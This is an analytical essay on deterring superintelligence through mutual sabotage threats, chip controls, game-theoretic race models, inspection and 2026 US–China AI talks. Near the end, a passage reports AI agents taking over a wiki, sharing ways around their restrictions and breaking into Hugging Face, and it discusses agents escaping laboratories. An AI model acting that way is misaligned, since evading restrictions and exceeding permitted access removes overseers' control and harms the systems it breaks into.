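*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses the spread of AI under the heading of nonproliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that a company selling advanced chips would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, cameras with tamper-evident seals would show that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove that they had disposed of old ones.

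Changes to the chips' built-in software would support the paperwork. A chip could estimate which country it was in by timing signals from known landmarks. It could also stop working unless it regularly received a new cryptographic authorisation, or refuse to connect to chips not on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues say these features would reduce smuggling but not provide perfect security, and would spread gradually as owners replaced old chips.

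The plan for model weights is less ambitious. It aims to secure laboratories against well-funded terrorists and against employees who might leak a model for ideological reasons. The authors consider security against a superpower implausible, partly because a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals and would be hard to replace. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that pass certain capability thresholds, such as matching an expert virologist.

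These measures are a reasonable way to stop terrorists, who cannot build a chip factory or openly buy 100,000 chips. They work less well against outside states, because most of them are legitimate customers. A location check can confirm that a chip sold to India is still there, but not whether it is being used for a secret project. The approved lists and authorisations could help, but only if the seller were prepared to switch off another government's computers. Many middle powers also have intelligence services much closer in skill to a superpower's than to a terrorist group's, so one of them could steal a model even from a laboratory that met the proposed standard.

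Controls on chips also depend on few companies being able to make them. MIRI's governance team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could hold other countries back even if not every country joined. That is plausible while a dangerous project needs a very large number of chips, but much less plausible once a few thousand are enough.

China would have to cooperate as well. Hendrycks and colleagues think it might, since the United States worked with both China and the Soviet Union to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of self-interest. After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material under the Nunn–Lugar programme. But publishing models is a commercial strategy for Chinese companies and makes other countries less dependent on American models, so China would give up more by withholding them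 than it did by locking away uranium.

### Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

In 1963 Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union. Sabotage played only a small part in limiting the spread, and only some of the factors that helped more apply to AI.

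| What slowed the spread of the bomb | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make | Partly: few companies can make the best chips, but they sell them in large numbers |
| Inspectors account for nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No |
| A great power's protection makes a bomb less necessary for its allies | Partly: allies can use a great power's AI instead of building their own |
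| A country does not need a bomb to run its economy | No |
| Nobody can copy a finished bomb | No |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium ore, but only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips. Chips also become obsolete within several years, while plutonium stays usable for much longer, so a state cut off from new chips would gradually fall behind. This is probably the best argument for using nonproliferation to prolong the standoff.

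Economic incentives make advanced AI much harder to renounce than nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan renounced nuclear weapons without becoming poorer, and they could still use nuclear power. A country that gave up advanced AI might lose a great deal of income, and permitted AI is much harder to distinguish from dangerous AI than a reactor is from a warhead.

Nuclear deterrence could also tolerate failures to stop proliferation, and there are now seven nuclear states beyond the first two. When Pakistan or North Korea built a bomb, the world became more dangerous, but the older nuclear powers could still retaliate against an attack. A standoff over superintelligence could fail completely if a single state built it, because that state might take away every other state's ability to retaliate, or lose control of what it had built.

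## Could the standoff be kept in place for good?

If states could maintain the standoff forever at a low enough yearly risk, it would end the acute risk period. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only for "some years", but nuclear history gives some reason to think it could last longer. Nuclear deterrence between rivals dates from 1949, and people have predicted its failure for most of that time. In 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. The arms race continued for much longer than that, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

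Governments kept deterrence working partly by fixing its weaknesses. The superpowers put missiles on submarines, for example, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Perry World House describes nuclear-armed states still investing in deterrence in 2026, even though the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals had expired. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and do more to protect other European states, while the United States plans much stronger missile defences. Such investment can also do harm, because a rival may lose confidence in its own deterrent if it doubts that its missiles would get through American defences.

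States could maintain an AI standoff in a similar way. Barnett and Scher point out that governments could deliberately increase both visibility and their capability for sabotage. Countries could agree never to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and start tracking every AI chip before anyone had built a secret stockpile. Barnett and Scher even ask whether there is an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers".

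### Dismantling data centres and chip plants

Barnett and Scher's suggestion of dismantling data centres and chip plants would lengthen breakout times, because a state that cheated would have to rebuild them first. But better algorithms would gradually shorten those times again. If the compute needed for a breakout falls by 3x a year, scrapping 99% of all AI chips offsets about 4.2 years of progress. At 6x a year, it offsets 2.6 years. To keep up with even the 3x rate, states would have to scrap two-thirds of their remaining computing power every year. At that rate, a stock equal to 1.5 million H100s, the size of today's largest data centre, would shrink to about 6,200 after five years and 25 after ten. Long before then, states would be giving up nearly every useful AI service, and a cheating state could hide the few chips it needed.

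A rollback is much more likely to last if algorithmic progress fades. In the earlier example where progress started at 3x and slowed each year, the total saving never exceeded 243x, so scrapping 99.6% of the hardware once would cancel it. A permanent rollback therefore depends on research running out of large improvements or on states restricting the research.

A permanent standoff also depends on governments not changing their minds. Navies scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, leaving shipyards free to build again. States that had dismantled their chip plants would take longer to rearm, but their engineers would still know how to rebuild the plants.

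### Making deterrence an institution

A more ambitious idea, multi-sovereign deterrence, would replace the informal standoff with a permanent organisation. The organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few closely monitored sites, develop advanced AI there, and let member states use it for approved purposes.

To stop dangerous work, the organisation could cut off a violator's access to AI models or chips, or a large minority of members, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch off the hardware. As a last resort, a single state could attack the sites, which would be far from any city.

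Under joint policing by the United States and China, either power could protect a friend by refusing to act. The minority vote would solve this problem and filter out many mistakes. If ten members each had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a quiet year, and their errors were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was wrong, but only about a 1% chance that three or more were wrong at once. But the right to attack alone, which protects members against a corrupt organisation, also lets one mistaken government start a war.

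The larger difficulty is getting started, because the United States and China would have to hand over most of their best hardware to a body that neither controlled, a far greater concession than admitting inspectors. The organisation would also keep developing advanced AI, so its members could still lose control of what it built. Multi-sovereign deterrence would manage development permanently, using the threat of sabotage mainly to enforce the rules.

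Making the standoff permanent would also risk lock-in, in which harmful values or a lasting tyranny become impossible to change. Barnett and Scher count lock-in among the core risks of AI and rate the risk as medium in a world of sabotage threats. A body that nobody could overthrow might be good at preventing a breakout but very bad at correcting its own mistakes.

### Keeping a weapon and going without one

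The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a more basic weakness. The United States and Russia deter each other while both keep their nuclear weapons. Each has to refrain from using them, which is a small sacrifice because using them would bring terrible retaliation. Under MAIM, both sides would have to refrain from ever obtaining superintelligence.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an EA Forum post, separates the decision to build nuclear weapons from the decision to use them. With a few assumptions, the decision to use them is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if they catch a stag together, but each would rather hunt rabbits alone if the other will desert. Once each trusts the other to hunt the stag, neither has a reason to change. A nuclear peace can be stable in this way, because a state that expects peace gains nothing by launching. Superintelligence may be different,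 because a state may still gain a great deal by building it even if it expects its rival not to.

How reliable the threat must be depends on what a state expects to gain or lose from a bid for superintelligence. Let *G* be the net gain if nobody stops the bid, *K* the loss if rivals do, and *q* the probability that they do. The state expects to benefit from a bid when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qK*, so deterrence requires *q* to be at least *G*/(*G* + *K*).

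| Gain from a successful bid, compared with the loss from a failed one | Chance of being stopped needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 80% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

The gain from cheating would probably grow over time. As permitted AI improved, a cheat would have less work to do and be more confident of success. The benefits given up by waiting would grow too. If superintelligence could raise economic growth from 2% to 5% a year, an economy that had it would be a third larger after ten years than one that didn't, and more than twice as large after thirty. Governments would also have to justify the delay to people with incurable diseases.

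Better alignment research would also increase the temptation to make a bid. Fear of losing control is one of the main reasons for a state to hold back, so a state that thought it had solved alignment would expect a better outcome from one. Years of safety research could therefore make the standoff less stable, even while making superintelligence less dangerous.

Some factors would make the standoff easier to maintain. Permitted AI might provide most of the benefits, leaving less to gain from crossing the redline. Richer countries would also have more to lose from sanctions or war. And if leaders remained convinced that they could not control superintelligence, *G* would be negative and they would not want it even if nobody threatened them. But the standoff would then depend more on their fear of the technology than on deterrence, and that fear would have to survive every change of government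 forever.

### What a yearly risk would mean

Even a standoff that every government wanted to keep could fail through a crisis or a mistake. Published estimates of the chance that nuclear deterrence fails give a rough idea of the risk.

In 2008 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, estimated the annual risk of a full-scale nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. He counted one such crisis in about fifty years, or 2% a year. He then assumed a 10% to 50% chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10% to 50% chance that this would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying the three gives a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

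In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled a different route to war, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for a real attack and launch their missiles in response. They combined public records of false alarms with estimates of how often crises occur and how leaders would react. The top of their estimated range for the risk of such a war was more than a hundred times the bottom.

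The large uncertainty in both studies is justified. Great powers have never had a nuclear exchange, so the last steps of Hellman's calculation rest on judgement. Barrett and his co-authors had to rely on what governments had disclosed, and they left out deliberate attacks. Each study covers only some of the ways a war could start, so the total risk could be higher than either suggests. The risk also changes with politics and technology, and Perry World House thinks nuclear risks have grown considerably in recent years.

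The long peace doesn't settle whether a standoff can last indefinitely. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been about 46%. At 2% a year, it would have been about 21%. We should also be careful about drawing conclusions from our survival, because a terrible enough war would have left few people to study it.

An AI standoff would have about a 2% chance of failing within a century at the bottom of Hellman's range and a 39% chance at the top. The low figure might be acceptable for an arrangement with no replacement, but the high one would not be.

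Hellman's method also applies to attacks that begin with a false alarm about AI. In the earlier example, two powers watching each other had about a 10% chance of a false alarm in a quiet year. If leaders attacked after one alarm in ten, and one attack in twenty led to nuclear war, the yearly risk would be 0.05%, or about 5% over a century. If they attacked after half the alarms, and one attack in five led to nuclear war, the risk would be 1% a year, or about 63% over a century. These inputs are guesses, and whether a permanent standoff looks reasonable or reckless depends on them.

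Missed breakouts would add to the total. If each power had a 2% yearly chance of attempting one and its rival caught 90% of attempts, there would be about a 0.4% chance each year of a breakout that nobody noticed in time. Over a century, the chance of at least one would be about 33%. A missed breakout might fail or prove harmless, but a permanent standoff would have to survive every one.

The risk of war might also rise the longer a standoff lasted. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, states would have only missile strikes left to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable. Events outside AI could add to the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

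### Does restraint count as an equilibrium?

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual assured destruction has an equilibrium in which nobody attacks. Some critics of MAIM argue that MAIM has no such equilibrium. They say superintelligence might bring almost unlimited wealth and power to whoever builds it first, so a state would accept nearly any risk for a chance at it. Sabotage only delays a project, and rivals may disagree about which projects warrant it. The critics therefore expect reckless races and early attacks.

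The claim that there is no equilibrium is wrong if taken literally. If racing is better for each state whatever the other does, then both states racing is an equilibrium, though a terrible one. John Nash proved that every game with finite payoffs and finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. An infinite prize would violate the requirement of finite payoffs, but extinction could then count as an infinite loss, and the expected payoff from racing would be undefined. The objection is stronger if it claims only that mutual restraint is not an equilibrium.

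#### Models of a race without sabotage

Several recent models support that version. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows progress, so a state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. Both therefore cut safety to the minimum, although both would be better off if neither did. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that states care about relative capability and give no weight to a shared disaster.

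Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, includes the disaster and finds that it makes no difference. Two identical, risk-neutral states decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer damage *D*. If the loser gets nothing from a safe deployment, the payoffs are:

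Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

A state expects the same damage whether it leads or follows, so the damage doesn't affect which it prefers. Each state prefers to go first whenever the prize, *V*, is greater than *I*/π, which is 1.25 if π is 80% and *I* is 1. If *D* is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is above 26.25. Between those two values, each state would deploy even though it expected to end up worse off, to avoid coming second. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to about 251 and the lower one stays at 1.25.

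A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to deploy first. With *D* at 100, a state that expected its own AI to be safe 80% of the time and its rival's 75% of the time would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, so concern about loss of control could make such a state cheat sooner.

The damage cancels only because the follower cannot stop the leader. Tan states that his game begins with the race under way and the rival accelerating by default. If sabotage let the follower stop the leader nine times in ten, the follower would avoid most of the damage by holding back. In the same example, a state would then prefer to deploy first only if the prize exceeded about 24, even if it thought its own deployment would go unopposed. With *D* at 1,000, the prize would have to exceed about 226. Reliable sabotage therefore makes fear of a shared disaster a reason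 for restraint again, but this effect shrinks as sabotage becomes less reliable.

#### Models in which restraint can be stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries choosing between normal and accelerated development. When the perceived downsides of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race. But the model assumes that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence. Cooperation here means building it more carefully, so the result has little bearing on a standoff in which nobody is ever allowed to build it.

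The model in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, is closer to the question because it lets states pause. Two states choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Their best choice depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain they are that superintelligence is possible. Four situations can result:

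- If the cost of catastrophe is high enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other.
- If it is low compared with the fear of losing, both race.
- In between, both pausing and both racing can be stable, and the outcome depends on trust.
- When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races to catch up.

This is a counterexample to the claim that restraint can never be an equilibrium, and it doesn't require sabotage. Some of the details make a permanent standoff look less likely, though. Racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level, and mutual sabotage tends to keep them level. Confidence that superintelligence is possible also encourages racing, and that confidence would probably grow as permitted AI approached the redline. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly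 see loss of control as a serious danger, but that trend could reverse after a decade without an accident.

#### A model with sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the United States and China the option that the other models leave out. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but when the game is played once, the equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other. The standoff in this model settles into continuous attacks rather than quiet deterrence. The war games described earlier ended similarly.

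Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play often helps rivals cooperate because they can punish a betrayal later, but a state that had won a decisive advantage might never face that punishment.

The objection is therefore a good argument against relying on restraint forever, but it doesn't prove that restraint is impossible. Restraint can be stable if sabotage is reliable enough or if states fear superintelligence enough. Cheaper computing and better defences could make sabotage less reliable, and progress on alignment could make states less afraid. In the last version of Root's model, the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could give the two countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation, and so something to negotiate about besides each other's attacks.

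## Does the threat of sabotage push rivals towards inspection?

A standoff that cannot safely last forever could still be worth having if it led states to admit each other's inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would. They write that the threat of sabotage gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures", so that states need not rely on spying alone when they decide whether to attack (quoted by David Abecassis in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*).

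### The leverage argument

A rival may sabotage a state's harmless AI projects by mistake, and the state can lower that risk by proving that they are harmless. Suppose a country owns a $50 billion data centre that runs ordinary AI services, and each year there is a 2% chance that a rival mistakes it for a destabilizing project and destroys it. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If inspections cut the chance of a mistaken attack to 0.2%, they reduce the expected loss by $900 million a year, which is enough to pay for many inspectors.

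Sabotage could also enforce a halt. If the United States and China only promised to stop, each would have to trust the other, and a state that discovered cheating would have no agreed way to end it. In a standoff, both governments have already prepared to disable a forbidden project. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states will not rush to set up verification without a strong reason. They think deterrence provides one, and that it could put pressure even on states reluctant to cooperate.

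Instead of accepting inspection, a threatened state can bury, disperse or hide its projects, or threaten its rival in return. Iraq started a secret weapons programme after Israel bombed Osirak, and Iran suspended cooperation with international nuclear inspectors within two weeks of the American bombing in June 2025. Both states were responding to an attack that had already happened, so these cases are weaker evidence about what a threat alone would do.

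Iraq in 2002 is a closer test. United Nations weapons inspectors had been out of the country since December 1998, but Saddam Hussein let inspectors back in when the United States threatened to invade, so a threat can win inspections. The inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and American investigators later concluded that Iraq had none, but the United States had invaded anyway in March 2003. A government that fears attack has a reason to prove its innocence only if it believes the proof will protect it. China could also refuse an American demand much more easily than Iraq could.

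### The circularity objection

Abecassis thinks the leverage argument is circular. To threaten sabotage, a state needs a redline it can monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues set theirs at a fully autonomous intelligence recursion, which outsiders would struggle to detect without inspections. The state would therefore need inspectors inside the rival's laboratories before it could make the threat that was supposed to get them in.

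Abecassis sees one way out, which is for a state to threaten a rival's ordinary data centres, or things unrelated to AI, unless the rival allows inspections. The state would not need to know anything about a secret project. But he calls such a threat unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and warns that anything a rival disclosed under threat would need very close checking. It would also be much more aggressive than the threat MAIM relies on, which is to sabotage a rival only if it attempts something dangerous.

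Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a standoff can begin with espionage and ambiguous redlines. The two sides would keep discussing what each would tolerate. If talks failed, a limited early attack would show the rival that it had gone too far. States could draw more precise redlines later, as inspections let them see more.

The reply is sound in principle, because a state needs less evidence to request an inspection than to order an attack. In the earlier example, a single alarm from a good intelligence service was correct about 27% of the time, which is high enough to justify requesting an inspection but too low to justify attacking a nuclear power.

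The rival's answer then provides more evidence. Suppose a state attempting a breakout always refuses inspection, while an innocent state refuses one time in ten. A refusal raises the probability of a breakout from 27% to 79%. If innocent states refuse half the time, it rises only to 42%, and the government that asked learns very little. So the method works if innocent states usually accept inspection, which depends on what they would lose by being inspected.

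Inspection also requires more precise redlines than the threat of sabotage does, because an inspector has to answer a definite question, such as how many chips a site holds or whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. States would have to agree on what "fully autonomous" research means before anyone could inspect for it.

### Why innocent states refuse

States could often negotiate the same result that an arms race would produce, and save the money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that they seldom do because monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and then even two governments that would prefer a deal may keep arming. The paper's main model lets only one side arm, but its online appendix shows that the main results hold when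 both can.

Talks about a nuclear test ban ran into this problem in 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, to check whether suspicious tremors were underground tests. Khrushchev offered two or three, and suspected the inspectors would be spies. That summer the two governments and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside, but the ban did not cover underground tests.

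Inspectors may learn things unrelated to the agreement. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Vaynman, gives other military capabilities and possible targets as examples. Inspecting AI could also expose commercial secrets, because the same data centre may serve an army, a bank and a secret research project. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a related dilemma in which states may want to limit a technology's military uses but not its valuable civilian ones.

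#### When the inspector is also the saboteur

In a standoff, the government that sends the inspectors is also preparing to sabotage the project. Its inspectors might learn much of what a saboteur needs to know, including where the power lines enter the building, how the cooling works, what software the machines run and who has access to them.

The yearly chance of losing a project is the chance that a rival attacks multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. Inspections should reassure the rival and so make an attack less likely, but they also make an attack more likely to succeed. The figures below are assumptions.

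| Case | Chance of an attack in a year | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of losing the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Inspection reassures the rival a great deal | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Inspection reassures the rival a little | 3% | 80% | 2.4% |

If inspections double the chance that an attack on a data centre succeeds, they have to cut the chance of an attack by more than half for the owner to benefit. They might not if the most likely reason for an attack is a war over Taiwan, since a rival at war would want to destroy the data centre even if its inspectors had found it harmless.

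Nuclear inspectors were less dangerous to the superpowers than AI inspectors would be to rivals under MAIM. An American who counted Soviet missiles on land didn't learn where the Soviet submarines were, so the Soviet Union could still retaliate after a surprise attack. MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, so their owners have nothing equivalent to those submarines.

Iraq again shows how inspection can go wrong. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed buildings belonging to the services that protected Saddam Hussein. The next month, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN inspection teams to eavesdrop on those services. Iraq never readmitted the agency that ran those teams, and the inspectors who arrived in 2002 worked for a new one.

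Supporters of MAIM could answer that they want projects to be vulnerable. If inspections make sabotage easier, they also make the threat against a real breakout more credible, and each side gains the same advantage over the other. This is a fair point about sabotage, but inspectors can also help their government copy what they see. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 former American officials defended AI safety talks partly because the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to disclose less.

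Innocent states would agree to inspection more readily if a neutral body carried it out, or if the technology used revealed only whether a site complies. Without such safeguards, many of them would refuse, so a refusal would not be good evidence of guilt.

### Seventy-seven years of nuclear arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually move from threats to inspections, and later lost most of what they had agreed.

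| Year | Event | Years since the Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | 0 |
| 1972 | The superpowers sign the ABM Treaty and SALT I, which freezes their numbers of missile launchers | 23 |
| 1987 | They sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which bans a whole class of missiles and provides for on-site inspection | 38 |
| 1991 | They sign START, which cuts their long-range arsenals and also provides for on-site inspection | 42 |
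| 2002 | The United States leaves the ABM Treaty | 53 |
| 2019 | The INF Treaty ends | 70 |
| 2026 | New START, the last treaty limiting the two long-range arsenals, expires in February | 77 |

The 1972 agreements support Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to the circularity objection. Neither superpower admitted inspectors; each relied on its own spy satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. So espionage was enough for a first agreement, and inspections came fifteen years later. But the agreements limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos and submarines under construction. Satellites could also count large data centres, so the precedent is encouraging for a limit on data centres but much less so for a ban on a kind of research.

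On-site inspection came 38 years after the first Soviet bomb. The talks themselves were much quicker. SALT I took two and a half years, the INF Treaty took six, including a long break, and START took nine. In about three to six years, the illustrative AI project discussed earlier would become small enough to hide. To reach on-site inspection by then, states would have to move six to thirteen times as fast as the superpowers did. If they skipped the decades of rivalry and began serious talks at once, they would only have to match the pace of SALT I or the INF Treaty.

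#### What brought the inspectors in

Fear of nuclear war helped persuade the superpowers to negotiate, but it cannot explain the timing, because they had been afraid since the 1950s and the inspections came in 1987. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement*, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, offers a better explanation, which is that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and the Soviet Union accepted inspections two years later. If she is right, rivals in an AI standoff might have to wait for a similar political change before they can agree to inspections, and no threat can produce that change on schedule.

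States also sign treaties for reasons other than safety. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival) and argues that the Nixon administration pursued a combination of them when it negotiated the ABM Treaty. The Chinese or American government might likewise accept inspections because it expects them to hold its rival back more than itself.

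#### How the agreements came apart

The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that governments also abandoned the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Hendrycks had used the Open Skies Treaty as a model for transparency about AI.

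Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Perry World House names two main obstacles to extending the treaty: the war and American worries that China's nuclear build-up had made the arsenal allowed under the treaty too small. It doubts that states can adapt the old two-sided model to three nuclear powers of similar rank.

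When these treaties ended, the United States and Russia still had their missiles and could still deter each other. States that let an AI agreement lapse might not be able to return to their earlier standoff. If better algorithms had made dangerous projects small by then, the threat of sabotage would no longer work.

### US–China talks in 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks about AI in 2026, two years after a first round in Geneva, but did not discuss inspecting each other's laboratories. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, China's government announced that they had agreed to a dialogue. The White House did not confirm this at the time, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

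In September, before Xi visited Washington, American officials proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. The summit produced a channel for reporting such incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

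In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement and does not restrain either country's AI development. She therefore classes it as a set of confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the danger of accidental escalation) rather than as arms control.

The two governments had scheduled the next exchange for November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

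Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), there were no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Lonergan mentions a similar agreement from 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new military understanding covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit what either country may build.

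#### Neither government wants to slow down

In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and anything else that might control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He promised guardrails a day later but did not explain how the two positions fit together.

China's government has also rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees such calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Beijing is more willing than Washington, though, to discuss common rules. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for joint work on globally applicable standards. But a country could follow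 safety standards and still develop AI as fast as possible.

A bigger American lead might not change Washington's position. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A standoff would make slowing down even harder, since mutual sabotage tends to keep the two countries close together.

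Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to worry about how to enforce one. The United States and China are not yet open to a deal to halt AI development.

### Did fear of sabotage restart the talks?

The two governments' announcements about these talks mention incidents, testing, misuse and human control. If fear of sabotage were behind the talks, we would expect the governments to discuss which projects each would attack, how to keep data centres visible and who might inspect them, but the announcements don't mention these topics. The omission is not conclusive, because a government that feared sabotage might not want to admit it. But the leverage argument works only if the other side has noticed the threat, and neither government has announced one.

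Abecassis asks why states are not already using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop each other's AI progress. The United States still prefers export controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to develop its own. On his account, export controls, which are milder than sabotage, have encouraged self-sufficiency rather than openness. The comparison with sabotage is loose, because a Chinese company cannot escape the controls by showing that its data centre is harmless.

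Accidents are a more likely explanation for the incident channel than the threat of sabotage. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Imran Khalid, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a disused German software wiki in the spring of 2026, posted there about 18,000 times and shared ways to get around their restrictions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The United States proposed the incident channel about ten weeks later.

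The July break-in cannot be why the talks resumed, however, because China had announced the dialogue in May. Fear of losing control of AI may have contributed. Xi warned publicly of a "loss of control" in June, and in Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Public statements cannot show how much of this is fear and how much is diplomacy.

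The channel could still make a standoff safer. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese network, China might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But neither side would learn what the other's laboratories were building unless the other chose to report it.

Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie researcher, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own sake, whatever the other does. That could work well against accidents, since a laboratory that contains its agents benefits even if its competitors don't contain theirs. A country that halted alone would fall behind, though. Fear of accidents might make both governments want a halt, but each would still need to know that the other had stopped and have some way to respond if it hadn't. Hendrycks and Khoja could therefore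 be right that an agreement needs enforcement, even though the threat of sabotage does not seem to have brought the two governments together.

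## Can verification be ready before the standoff fails?

States can replace the standoff with an agreement only if they learn to check each other's AI projects while the threat of sabotage still works. They are therefore in a race against time:

time to build verification + time to negotiate + time to put the agreement into effect < time the standoff lasts

If governments build verification systems while they negotiate, the slower of the two tasks determines how long verification takes to be ready. It is hard to estimate how long the standoff would last, but on the illustrative figures used earlier, a dangerous project would become small enough to hide in about three to six years.

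Inspectors would have to check four things, and their methods are much further along for some than for others.

| What to check | Main methods | What they would catch | What they could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Registers, sales records, inspections, tracking from the factory | Most large clusters and new chips | Smuggled chips, small clusters | Mostly usable now |
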